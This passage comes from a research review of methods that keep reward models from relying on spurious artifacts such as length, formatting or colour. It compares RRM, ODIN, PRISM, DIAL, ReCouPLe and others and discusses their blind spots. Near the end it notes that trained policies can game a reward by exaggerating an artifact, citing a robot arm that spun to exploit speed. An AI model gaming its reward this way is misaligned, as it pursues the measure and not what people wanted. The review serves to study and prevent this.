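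The choice of training tasks also helped in these tests, alongside the reasons. The larger cube was red in one training task and blue in the other, and the background colours were likewise reversed between the two puck tasks. The language model already knows what "larger" means, but the network that processes movements has to learn it. If the larger cube had been red in every task, that network could have linked the word "larger" to redness and still minimised the loss. The shared reason seems to have helped the network use the contrast between tasks, since the ordinary model was trained on the same contrast and made less use of it.

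The reasons were also always true, and none were left out for being too obvious, because a computer generated them from the rule or the reward behind the labels. In the strict version, omitting a reason would harm the reward model, because the loss pushes it to reward the two movements equally for anything unmentioned. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that real reasons may be noisy or costly to collect, and that they tested only in simulation. They propose asking for reasons only where they would be most informative.

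They also report a correlation of 0.924 between reward accuracy on shifted data and the success of policies trained on the reward. This is encouraging, since accuracy was a poor guide in Tien and colleagues' experiments, perhaps because they measured it on pairs from the same source as the training data. But the correlation comes from a test of transfer to new tasks, not from the tests with swapped colours. On the one task absent from training, the four kinds of reward model were 54.7% to 66.3% accurate. The correlation supports testing reward models on shifted data, but it doesn't show that accuracy there can replace testing the policy.

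### What the methods miss and what they remove

Most of these methods turn one problem into another. Instead of asking which reward explains the comparisons, designers have to decide what should not count, and they can be wrong about that too:

| Method | What someone must know | An artifact it can miss | A real preference it can remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| RRM | That only fit to the prompt matters | Agreeing with the user | Avoiding dangerous content |
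| ODIN | That length is the artifact | Bold text | A wish for detail |
| PRISM | Which features are artifacts, and how to score them | Any feature not on the list | Helpfulness, if it is on the list |
| Selective Tie Learning | A rewrite that changes only the artifact | Anything the rewrite leaves alone | A taste for what the rewrite changes |
| DIAL | What answers in the new setting look like | A pattern common to both settings | A preference that applies in only one setting |
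| ReCouPLe | Why the rater chose | A pattern that always accompanies the reason | Something the rater didn't mention |

Penalising one artifact can make a reward model rely more on another. Suppose that in every training pair the better answer is one unit more accurate, one unit longer and one unit more heavily formatted, and that the weights on these features must add up to 2. The weights with the smallest sum of squares are then 0.67 for each feature. If a penalty forces the weight on length to zero, they become 1 for accuracy and 1 for formatting. The model now relies more on accuracy but also more on formatting, and a test that only measures reliance on length would miss the increase in reliance on formatting.

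Removing a real preference is harder to notice than missing an artifact, because the usual measurements improve when the preference is removed. The rater who needed enough text for a five-minute talk wanted length for its own sake. A model trained on ties between long and short answers can't serve that rater, yet its lower correlation with length would look like an improvement. It would be fairer to have people compare the padded answer with the original before labeling the pair a tie. The label would be right if most of them had no preference; otherwise, the pair should remain an ordinary comparison.

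Success with planted artifacts is only limited evidence that a method will work on unknown ones. The stock phrase in the RRM test was identical every time and unrelated to quality, and the cube's colour was equally easy to separate from its size. Natural artifacts vary in degree and often accompany something people value, as jargon accompanies expertise. The researchers also knew what they had planted, so they could test for it. RRM and DIAL are more informative here because neither method requires researchers to specify the artifact. In a stricter test, one team would plant several artifacts and another would train the reward model without knowing what they were.

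Researchers also fix the strength of the artifacts they plant. In the RRM test, an answer either had the phrase or didn't, and the reward model chose among a fixed set of answers. But a trained policy can exaggerate an artifact, as Tien and colleagues' spinning robot arm did with speed. A method that reduces the weight on an artifact by 90% would still fail if the policy could increase the artifact tenfold. Of the experiments described here, only DIAL's reinforcement learning test let a policy keep generating new answers in response to the reward. That test used 227 prompts and a choice between answering and refusing.
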